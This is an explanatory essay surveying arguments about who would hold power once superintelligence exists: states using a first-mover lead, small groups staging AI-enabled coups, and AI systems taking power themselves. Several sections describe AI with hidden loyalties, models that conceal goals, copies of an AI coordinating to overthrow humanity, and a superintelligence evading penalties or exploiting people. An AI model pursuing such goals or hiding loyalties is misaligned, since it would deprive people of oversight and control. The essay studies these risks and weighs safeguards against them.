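This calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently, which would be dangerous to rely on. A decoy that fools one interceptor might fool all twenty, and interceptors would not stop a bomb delivered by truck.

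Amadori and colleagues list another possibility, a cyberattack that completely disables the rival's ability to retaliate. It would have to work against nearly every weapon on the first attempt, and the attacker could never rehearse it on the real systems. A superintelligence might manage this, but its owner would have to trust the system's judgment that the attack would work before risking a war.

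In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang also expect AI that improves AI to lead to new "superweapons". They call the result a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and compare that state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they expect rivals to sabotage a project before it gets that far. Their comparison is about a nation that alone has superintelligence, so a rival that built a somewhat worse one might break the monopoly without catching up.

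### Factories that build factories

Thousands of interceptors per missile would require far more industry than any country has today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, explains how industry might grow that much. Building more machines has never made output grow explosively, because machines need people to operate them and the number of people is limited. If AI and dextrous robots could replace nearly all skilled workers, factories could make the parts for more factories, and industry could keep doubling.

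MacAskill and Moorhouse give two rough calculations of how fast robots and automated factories might multiply. In one, a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. Because the robot works about five times as many hours, it brings in $250,000 a year, and after running costs it pays for itself in less than six months. If its owner spent all the proceeds on more robots, the stock could double every six months. In the other calculation, automated factories take two years to reproduce themselves and use three-quarters of their capacity to do so, so their number would double about every two and a half years.

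In the first calculation, a leader has sixteen times as many robots after two years as it started with, while in the second it has 1.75 times as many factories. A rival might be unable to resist a leader after a sixteenfold increase, but large countries already differ in industrial output by more than a factor of 1.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. So a leader might have designs for overwhelming weapons well before it had the factories to make them.

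Some weapons don't need a vast industrial base. By one estimate, one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so a state might build such a force quickly and in secret. However, the country with the best AI might not be the one whose industry grows fastest. Authoritarian states could reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules, and so might gain power over democracies.

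### Making a temporary advantage permanent

Weapons are not the only way to turn a lead into lasting dominance. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several others that a country or company could use while it was ahead:

- It could secure rare earth minerals and materials for making chips before others realised how valuable they would become.
- It could buy the best sites for power generation, or sign deals for exclusive rights to them.
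- It could build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where ownership is unclear, and become very hard to remove.
- It could file patents on an unprecedented scale.
- It could use its temporary influence to shape national and international regulation in its own favour.

The solar farms could be worth more than all the rest. Humanity produces energy equivalent to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could increase the world's energy use a hundredfold. The first state to do this could have many times as much energy as the whole world uses today without taking any land from its neighbours.

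Some of these advantages would hold only as long as others respected them. A government that feared domination could ignore a patent or cancel a mining contract, and a solar farm in the middle of the Pacific would need a navy to defend it. Early purchases could make the leader very rich and slow its rivals, but against a determined state the leader would eventually have to use or threaten force.

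MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI could help a victorious regime last. Human supporters or their children may change their minds, but a regime could store the values of its AI supporters and copy them exactly.

### Those who hope to win and those who fear a winner

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race to superintelligence. Once their victory looks certain, he would have them offer China a deal in which they share the technology's peaceful benefits and stay out of China's affairs, and China accepts limits on its spread. He thinks China would agree because it would know it had lost. He doesn't take victory for granted, and calls China a formidable adversary.

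Amodei has also written that AI companies in democracies need better models than China's if democracies are to prevail. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an earlier essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hoped that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage. He wrote that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. His company, Anthropic, claimed in a pitch deck reported by TechCrunch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. If there were several such companies, they might still keep one another in check.

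Others describe much the same outcome as a danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a strategic monopoly could support an unshakable totalitarian regime. MacAskill and Moorhouse list first-mover advantages among the ways power could become dangerously concentrated. In an earlier paper, *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom worried that a state, an elite group or an individual might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else. He didn't object to every singleton, however. He doubted there would be a cogent moral objection if the leader used its advantage to persuade the world to form a fair and representative government.

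Those who are hopeful about this prospect and those who warn about it rely on much the same argument, so their agreement adds little to the evidence for it. They disagree about what to do if the argument is right.

### The assumption that the builder keeps control

This view is right only if the builder keeps control of the system throughout. Otherwise the system might overpower the builder's rivals and then the builder too. Bostrom thought a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but added that the power would lie more directly in the system itself. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* likewise argues that victory would be worth having only if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues the goals people intended.

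Fast progress helps the builder against its rivals but makes the AI harder to control. If each version of the AI designs the next within weeks, the builder has only weeks to check whether the new version still follows instructions. If a builder with a three-month lead paused for three months of testing, it would lose that lead.

In 2023, OpenAI announced that it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Amadori and colleagues cite this as an example of confidence that control is possible, but OpenAI said that success wasn't guaranteed, and an ambitious research goal isn't evidence that the problem has a solution.

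### Whether a leader would use the advantage

A state could have a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it. The United States may have had one, or been in a position to get one, between 1945, when it built the first atomic bomb, and 1949, when the Soviet Union built its own. Bostrom notes that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, which Stalin rejected.

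Bostrom took this objection seriously and gave several reasons why people hold back. States rarely risk everything they have for a chance at more. Leaders may have moral scruples, and they know that revolutions seldom turn out as planned. Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred joined to exclude the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five. Finally, conquering the world by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm.

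Much of his answer is that an AI acting for itself might have none of these inhibitions. This is a good reply if the AI is in charge, but not if people are giving the orders. His more relevant point for that case is that conquest could become easier and less deadly. A government that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would face a much stronger temptation than President Truman did. With an even greater advantage, it might persuade foreign populations to lay down their arms.

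Fear might push a leader in the same direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a power might strike first if it expected its rivals to develop effective missile defences and so end its advantage. A leader in AI would know that even if it held back, the next state to build a superintelligence might not hold back. Amadori and colleagues note that a leader could use its lead to shut down all other AI programmes, which its government might sincerely describe as self-defence. A leader might decline to conquer the world, but it seems less likely to let a hostile rival catch up.

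### Which of the four claims are in dispute

If anyone builds a superintelligence, someone will be first, so the dispute over the first claim is whether anyone will build a machine so far above human ability. Adherents of the replacement doctrine doubt that anyone will.

People disagree more sharply about whether the lead would grow. Christiano argued that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and sells or leases its technology before it can dominate anyone. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. AI companies now have much larger budgets, and a project with 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase to produce as much. A reader objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world if it could overpower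 the world's armies.

Katja Grace raised a different problem, which a larger budget doesn't solve. Copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still work for many different owners. A developer that rented its system to banks, armies and foreign governments might supply most of the world's thinking without being able to tell any of those customers what to do.

The claim about weapons and industry is disputed mainly because designing something can be much faster than building it. If a leader needed five years to build its factories, its rivals would have that time to respond.

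The claim that a leader could coerce its rivals with little loss to itself depends heavily on whether it could make itself safe from nuclear retaliation. A rival that was certain to lose a war might still be able to destroy several of the leader's cities with only a few surviving warheads.

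## The view that a few people could use it to rule a country

A dictator can rule one country without disarming foreign nuclear powers, as long as most people in it obey and nobody stops those who do. Rulers have therefore always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. If machines did the same work, a ruler might no longer need those people.

### Rulers and the people they depend on

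In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume wondered at how easily the few govern the many. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but even he had to win over his praetorian guard. Hume thought a tyrant couldn't rule by fear alone, because his own strength doesn't reach far and people fear him only if they expect others to act for him.

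Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, applies Hume's remark to AI. His essay launched the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, though it gives his views, not the company's. He writes that the state's monopoly of force has always consisted of soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy, paid for by taxes on people's wages and production. Autonomous weapons could let a state use force without willing soldiers. Data centres could provide its revenue, and software could run much of the bureaucracy. The public might then have only "a small seat at the negotiating table", or none.

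Ball inserts the word "popular" before "opinion" when he quotes Hume. In Hume's own example, the emperor depended on the opinion of his guards, whatever the public thought. The distinction matters because replacing a ruler's guards with machines is a much smaller task than replacing a country's whole workforce, so a ruler might stop needing armed supporters long before he could do without taxpayers.

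### Why coups succeed or fail

A coup can have very few active participants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for Forethought, cites 60 soldiers in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. A group that small can't defeat an army, so it succeeds only if the rest of the army doesn't stop it.

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh tried to explain why soldiers join or resist a coup, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. An officer who hears on the radio that a general has taken the capital may be shot if he picks the losing side. If he thinks the plotters have a 70 per cent chance of winning, joining them is safer than resisting, even if he detests them, because his battalion alone is unlikely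 to change the result.

The plotters therefore need other officers to believe the coup will succeed. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it mostly means bluffing senior officers into thinking the army has already changed sides. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how hard it is for people on the ground to tell whether a coup is succeeding.

Mitchell Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's book *Seizing Power*, finds the case studies convincing but the statistics less so. The statistics rely on two patterns: high-ranking plotters succeed more often, and so do plotters in countries where earlier coups succeeded. Generals may succeed more often because they are better at bluffing, as Singh thinks, or because they command more troops.

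On either explanation, plotters need people who will fight for them or stand aside, and often too few do. The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They had tanks in Moscow, but their forces never stormed the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, there were about a dozen coup attempts a year in the 1970s, and roughly half failed.

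### Three ways AI could remove the check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such AI exists yet. They argue that it would introduce three risk factors, any of which could make a coup much easier even in an established democracy.

**Loyalty to one leader.** A government could build AI that obeys one person above everything else, including the law. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state is the lawful commander-in-chief, so his demand that the robots obey him sounds reasonable. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, and the flaw does no visible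 harm until he gives an illegal order.

An AI system could have a **hidden loyalty**, appearing to serve the army or the public while really serving someone else. It would pursue their interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had planned for, unlike a backdoor that only triggers some fixed misbehaviour. If AI systems design their own successors, a hidden loyalty could also pass from a company's internal models to the ones it later sells to the army.

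Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and colleagues call the deception that developers can currently train into models basic and easy to discover. They think it would be very difficult today to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, but expect this to become easier once AI does most of the research and few people are watching. Detection methods will improve too, but an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it inspects, or may not get to see how the company trained its models.

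A few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves. By the study's estimates, the largest AI company could have an AI workforce equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people by 2030. The range is wide mainly because estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. The world has about 20 million full-time equivalent workers in research and development, so even the lowest estimate would give one company the equivalent of a quarter of them. An executive who restricted the best model to his own office, perhaps on security grounds, would have AI lawyers, strategists and hackers that nobody else could match.

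### Who is best placed, and by what routes

The people best placed to seize power are heads of state, the leaders of AI companies and senior military officers. A head of state has legal authority over the army but may not understand the AI, while a company's chief executive has the best models but no army. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to seize power is someone who at first wants much less than total power, and who may sincerely believe that giving up control would lead to disaster. They don't say how common such people are, so they show that a coup could become easy, but not that anyone would attempt one.

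They describe six main routes:

- A head of state orders a coup, and military machines carry it out because they put his orders above the law.
- Somebody outside the chain of command takes over military machines that were secretly loyal to him all along.
- A group with far better hacking tools than everyone else disables some of the army's machines and takes control of others. This would be easier if a single company's AI had designed most of them, because they might share the same flaws.
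- A company with automated factories quickly turns them over to making weapons. In the study's scenario, the government tries to break up a monopoly, and its chief executive responds with a swarm of tiny drones.
- Army officers hack the AI adviser that most of their colleagues use, and it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.
- An elected leader with exclusive access to the best AI wins landslides, prosecutes opponents selectively and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign country. He then takes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

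Plotters would use a hacked adviser the way Singh's plotters used radio. If Singh is right about coups, hacking the adviser could be one of the most effective routes to power, and it requires no robots. If high-ranking plotters win mainly because they command more troops, false advice would achieve less.

### Closing a parliament

Suppose a president loses an important vote and orders parliament closed. The table lists the people whose cooperation the president would need today, and those the president would still need if machines did the work.

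| Step | Who must comply today | Who must still comply with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Write a decree and find legal grounds for it | Aides and government lawyers | Nobody |
| Pass on the order | The defence minister, generals and junior officers | Nobody, unless the machines require a second person's approval |
| Clear the building and guard the doors | A few hundred soldiers or police | Nobody on the day, though people may have to repair the machines later |
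| Keep the rest of the army in barracks | Commanders of other units | Any remaining human units, and whoever controls the other machines |
| Control the news | Broadcasters and network engineers | Owners of networks outside the president's control |
| Defy a court order to reopen parliament | Police and officials who would otherwise enforce it | Nobody |
| Disperse the crowds | Riot police | Nobody |
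| Keep the country running | Civil servants, taxpayers, and power and transport workers | Suppliers of chips, fuel and spare parts, often abroad |

Today thousands of people could obstruct the order, and some of them would do so publicly. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the public learned from the refusals that something was badly wrong, and Nixon resigned ten months later. If machines obeyed such an order, the public would get no such warning. If they refused, the only evidence might be a log entry that only the president's staff could read.

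Some refusals would matter much more than others. Software can easily replace a lawyer who won't write the decree, but a garrison commander with 5,000 armed soldiers can march to the capital. As long as the army still has units like his, the president has to persuade or deceive their officers.

The president's allies would also have reason to worry about what happens after he takes power. Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler with enough loyal AI could replace even his closest supporters. Dictators have usually had to keep paying their generals, but a general who helped this ruler take power might have nothing left to bargain with a year later.

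The right-hand column also omits the company that makes the machines. A president who no longer needs his army would need the company's permission to govern if its engineers could still change the software. He would depend on those engineers, or on an executive who can give them orders.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar describes a slower route in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In her invented scenario, an American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

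By 2032 AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox that would give the combined company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models produced for the council predict collapse if he does, so he drops his objection. By 2035 the US economy has tripled in size, which would mean growth of about 20 per cent a year if the boom began in 2029. Executives at Apex and Paradox could seize control openly by then, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of the council's proposals and decide what information its other members see.

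In this scenario, parliament stays open and elections continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines voters choosing whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits, and being content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everybody else believes.

Hadshar's written account lists two forces besides outright seizures of power. The first is a change in where governments get their money. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because productive workers pay more tax. That reason would largely disappear if most revenue came from a few AI companies. Davidson and colleagues note that oil states have had a similar problem, since governments that live on resource revenue are often less accountable to the public. The second force is damage to people's understanding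 of events. Voters who get their news and advice from systems those companies control may not realise they have a reason to object.

The Apex story ends quietly, but it still involves wrongdoing. The council's AI systems secretly favour Apex in ways that less advanced models can't detect, so the company depends on a hidden loyalty as well as on market forces. Without that loyalty, rival council members could use the same systems to find out what Apex was doing. Market forces would still weaken voters, but it is less clear that they would leave one small group in charge instead of several competing ones.

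In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, developers slow down long enough to make their superintelligence reliably obedient. A small committee of company executives and government officials then controls it, and so has power over humanity's future. The committee releases the system to the public, and rapid growth follows. Most people in the story do well, but this depends heavily on what the committee's members want.

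Some of the people who might sit on such a committee have acknowledged the danger. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the world could end up with "too much concentration of power". According to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, he said the results could be extremely dystopian if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He listed this risk second, after losing control of the future to AI. His warning does not limit what he or any other chief executive can do.

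### Scarce robots, rival companies and machines that refuse

Replacing an army would take a great many robots, which nobody has. This is a strong objection to the most complete version of the argument, in which machines do everything in the table's right-hand column. Electricity workers and lorry drivers could still bring a country to a halt by striking if no robots could do their jobs. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1, but we can't infer from a low hourly cost how soon factories could build millions of them.

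The objection is weaker when applied to seizing power. A few hundred machines might be enough to hold a parliament building if the rest of the army stayed in barracks. Small drones would be easier to mass-produce than humanoid soldiers, and taking power through false advice or political manipulation would require neither. A president with good software but few robots might therefore take power and then have trouble keeping it.

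Others object that no company would have AI much better than everyone else's. If several companies had similar models, opposition parties and journalists could use one company's model to check another's. A hacker would face defenders with comparable tools, and a company that secretly built weapons would have less of a head start. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single leading project would make a coup significantly more likely.

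Competition does much less to stop a head of state whose robot army is built to obey him. His opponents are unarmed, so he needs armed machines but not the best AI in the world. Parliament might have an equally capable model on its own computers and still be unable to get past the robots guarding its building. How long any company's advantage would last therefore matters very little for this route to power, though it matters a great deal for some others.

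A third reply is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, which could make machines safer than soldiers in one respect. The officers Singh describes often go along with a coup because they fear being on the losing side, but a machine has no career or family to protect. If it reliably refused, a false report that the rest of the army had joined the coup wouldn't change its behaviour.

However, a machine would first have to recognise the order as unlawful. The president in the example could begin by reporting a bomb in the parliament building and ordering an evacuation, which might be legal. He could then tell the machines to keep everybody out while the search continued, and extend the closure a day at a time. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems may have less context than people and be easier to fool with false information about recent events. A leader could also use a powerful AI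 adviser to search for the legal argument most likely to persuade the machines.

It is also hard to decide whose reading of the law the machines should follow. If they follow the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, those people gain far too much power. If they defer completely to a committee or a court, its members could stage a coup. If they follow only the text, somebody may find a loophole. The study recommends testing the machines on as many strange cases as possible before deployment, but doesn't claim that this would find every flaw.

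Human soldiers also make such judgements badly, but one regiment may believe the story about the bomb while another doesn't. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a refusal rule might work in every robot in an army or fail in all of them.

### Testing the proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguards: rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways of giving more people the power to prevent a coup. Some would put a person back into the right-hand column of the table, while others would help only if someone already in that column was willing to act.

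The most direct proposal is to divide control of military machines. Junior officers could each command a small group of them, or large operations could require approval from several officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto unlawful orders. How the officials are chosen matters more than how many must approve. Suppose five officials had to approve the closure of parliament, and each independently had a 30 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all five would agree is about one in 400. If the president had appointed them for their loyalty, and each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, it rises to 59 per cent.

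Dividing control also brings back the coordination game. If ten officers each command a tenth of the machines, the president can try to convince each of them that the other nine have already agreed. They would need a way to talk to one another that he couldn't block or fake.

A more speculative proposal is to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons at home, except against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. If that rule held, the president would still have to find human soldiers to guard the doors. He could try to get around the ban by calling his opponents foreign agents or by sending general-purpose robots, which may be why the study proposes similar limits on any robots that could quickly become a military force.

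A government might buy machines from several suppliers to guard against hidden loyalties. If three suppliers each provided a third of the army and one had corrupted its products, two-thirds of the machines would remain sound. But the coup in Ghana succeeded because most of the army did nothing, and sound machines that waited for the president's orders would do nothing either. Someone other than the president would need the authority to order them to defend parliament. The suppliers would also have to use different companies' AI to design the machines, or a single AI company could corrupt the machines from all three.

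Audits for hidden loyalties would help against a disloyal supplier, but they wouldn't protect parliament from machines that openly obey the president. A remote off-switch, which the study also recommends, could protect parliament in both cases, depending on who held it. Parliament's speaker could use it to stop the robots before they entered the building, but the president could use it to disable any machines sent to defend parliament.

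Sharing the best AI more widely would be most useful against the slower routes. Davidson and colleagues want AI for strategy and general intellectual work to be public where possible. Where it can't be, they want legislators from several parties, regulators, journalists and others to have access as good as the head of state's. An opposition with equally good advisers might expose the false bomb threat within hours, or notice that Apex's economic models always favoured Apex. Davidson and colleagues are more cautious about sharing AI for hacking and weapons. Ball likewise rejects complete decentralisation, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would not be free either.

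Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written limits on power that nobody can enforce. Before moving against parliament, a president who controls the machines could cancel the audits and replace the officials who have to approve his orders. Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to prevent most attempts, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, and leaders who might lose to a rival have their own reasons to keep the rules.

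They also say that the safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. A president who wants to abolish them today still needs the cooperation of legislators, officials and soldiers. Once he has replaced the officials and soldiers with AI, he will have much less reason to listen to the legislators.

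## The view that the superintelligence itself would hold the power

People who hold this third view agree that a superintelligence would give enormous power to anyone who controlled it, but they expect that nobody would control it. A president who had replaced his soldiers with machines would have nobody to send against the machines if they stopped obeying him. A state that had used a superintelligence to disarm its rivals would be in a similar position.

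### Gorillas and people

According to the Oxford Martin School's description of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), people hold their dominant position because their brains have abilities that other animals lack. Gorillas are much stronger than we are, yet their fate now depends more on us than on them. Bostrom argued that if machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them in the same way.

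Some governments protect gorillas and others let loggers clear their forests, and the gorillas have no say in either case. As Bostrom acknowledged, humans get to act first by designing the superintelligence, which is an important advantage that gorillas never had with people. If developers could choose a machine's goals and ensure that it kept them, humanity would be much better placed than the gorillas are.

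People who expect the first builder of a superintelligence to dominate think developers will learn to control it in time. Amadori and colleagues report that even these people accept that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could outmanoeuvre any human effort to restrain it. People who fear that a small group could use AI to rule a country also assume that the AI would obey that group.

Solving the control problem would change who held the power but would not reduce it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that this power is the fundamental danger, whether or not the system escapes control. He thinks many people wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk because they find a "rogue" superintelligence implausible.

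### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The starkest version of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can tell from a system's parameters how it will behave.
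2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals persistently.
3. Those goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would take the resources that people need to live.
5. If people resisted, they would lose.

They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

Few researchers would claim that they can read a large model's behaviour from its parameters. The claim about persistence is less alarming than it sounds, because Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" only to describe how a system behaves. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings, but it defends its queen and punishes mistakes as if it wanted to win. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts their example of a computer security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve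 files. One of the servers hadn't started because of a programming mistake, so the model found a way to start it and finished the task. This is good evidence that a model can persist at a task it was given, but the argument needs further evidence because it concerns systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

The claim that the goals will be wrong matters most, and Yudkowsky and Soares support it with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and this gave humans a taste for sweetness. Humans later invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy. Training might likewise produce a system that pursues something that just happened to coincide with pleasing people during training.

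In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that AI developers, unlike evolution, can pause the process, try unusual test cases and make changes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and that what works on those may fail on the first system strong enough to do so. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

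Kraus answers that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why the two kinds of system should differ so sharply. If each generation were only slightly more capable than the last, researchers could learn a good deal about the next one by testing the current one. A very fast intelligence explosion would make Yudkowsky and Soares's reply much stronger. They also think that any system clever enough to solve the alignment problem would be too clever to trust, but Kraus hopes that AI systems could help with alignment research before they become dangerous.

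MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If extinction depended on all five premises and on somebody building the machine, each of the six would need a probability of about 98 per cent on average, given the ones before it, which is a lot of confidence to have in claims about a machine that doesn't exist. MIRI could reply that things could go wrong in other ways if one premise fails. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has given a much lower figure of 10 to 20 per cent within three decades, though his estimate isn't conditional on governments failing to act.

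### An army of ordinary minds

Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes only that AI systems can do whatever a person working remotely could do. In his Cold Takes essay, he sets aside motive and asks what would happen if these systems coordinated to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

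Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies is only 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, so people would outnumber the copies by at least ten to one at first. His argument therefore depends on the number of copies growing. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

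Suppose there were 300 million copies at first and their number grew 3.4-fold each year, Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the world's capacity to run a fixed model is growing. They would outnumber the 8.3 billion people on Earth in under three years. Starting from the 520,000 copies in the earlier example, they would need nearly eight years. People would have to cooperate for most of that time, by making chips and building power stations, but Karnofsky expects them to do so willingly because AI would be so profitable.

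He also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could prevail. He replies that this balance wouldn't help if the AIs sided with one another against people. That is true, but his argument then depends as much on whether the AIs would coordinate as on how many there are. Copies of one model might share goals, but it is less obvious why a Chinese model and an American one, trained by different companies to serve different customers, would join forces against people.

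Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that revolutions can also begin suddenly, once people see a chance to act together and win. AIs with a reason to revolt could do the same. In a later Cold Takes essay, *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, he argues that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. His argument from numbers therefore also depends on the claim that training will produce the wrong goals.

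### Losing power without a fight

People could also lose power without any contest. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI did that work, companies and governments would have less reason to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues).

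Suppose a town and a group of data centres both need the water from one river. Today the government has several reasons to favour the town, whose residents pay taxes, run the hospitals, serve in the army and vote. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work, the residents' votes would be the only one of these reasons left. Ministers would ask an AI system what it would cost to keep the water for the town, because its forecasts were better than their officials'. If the government often overruled such advice, its economy might fall behind those of neighbouring countries, so the town could lose its water even if nobody had plotted against it.

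Hadshar's story about Apex AI starts in much the same way but ends with a few executives in charge. On this route the executives lose control too, because a chief executive who insisted on making every decision himself would lose business to a rival who let the AI decide. Amadori and colleagues note that this pressure may be especially strong in the armed forces, where commanders fear falling behind a less hesitant enemy.

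For this to happen, AI only has to be cheaper and better than the people it replaces, not far better than the best humans. Power might lie with thousands of competing automated companies and ministries, none of which people could redirect, rather than with one machine that rules the world.

Kulveit and colleagues think the danger is greatest if institutions drift away from human interests at the same time. If companies stopped serving people but the government still depended on people, it could tax or regulate the companies. Oil states have less accountable governments, but those governments still consist of people, so they are better evidence for rule by a few people than for rule by machines.

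People might survive for years after losing control of AI. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, has suggested that irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away, but that extinction would take ten to twenty.

### Trade or theft

Even a superintelligence that cared nothing for people might have reasons to keep them alive. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines one that needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Theft is more profitable than trade if it goes unpunished, and less profitable if people take the zinc back and impose a penalty. The system therefore trades only if it expects people to punish theft, which they will do if

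C < H

where C is the cost to people of punishing the theft and H is the harm they suffer if they let it go.

People could meet this condition if the system were fairly weak. Thompson's examples of penalties include fines, limits on electricity and computing power, and loss of internet access, all of which a company could impose on a model in its own data centre. The condition can still fail for small thefts, because a system that took a little at a time might never take enough to make punishment worthwhile. It would probably also fail for large thefts by a superintelligence. Thompson assumes that the kind of system people fear could evade or undo any penalty.

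He then asks what such a system would do. If people could flee to the territory of a rival superintelligence, it might take less from them so that they stayed. If they had nowhere to go, it might still leave them enough to keep producing, as a ruler who taxes his subjects does. In either case it takes part of their output instead of everything if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what it gains in the first year if it takes everything, s is what it then gains in each later year, and T is what it gains every year if it takes only a share. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values next year's gains compared with this year's.

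Suppose taking everything yields 100 tonnes of zinc in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, because ruined people produce little, while a tax yields 50 tonnes every year. The system will tax people if δ, the weight it gives next year's zinc relative to this year's, is at least 50/90, or about 0.56. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since a machine with backups has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more predatory.

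In Thompson's bleakest case, the system has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on and demand payment in advance for anything more. If the system were somewhat patient, it would pay, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. He says the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the system, that they can't leave, and that the system is impatient.

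This account is more hopeful about people's survival than about their power. A superintelligence that taxed people would take what it liked, and they couldn't stop it. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them, but argues that a patient owner would still provide them with food, healthcare and education if that raised their output.

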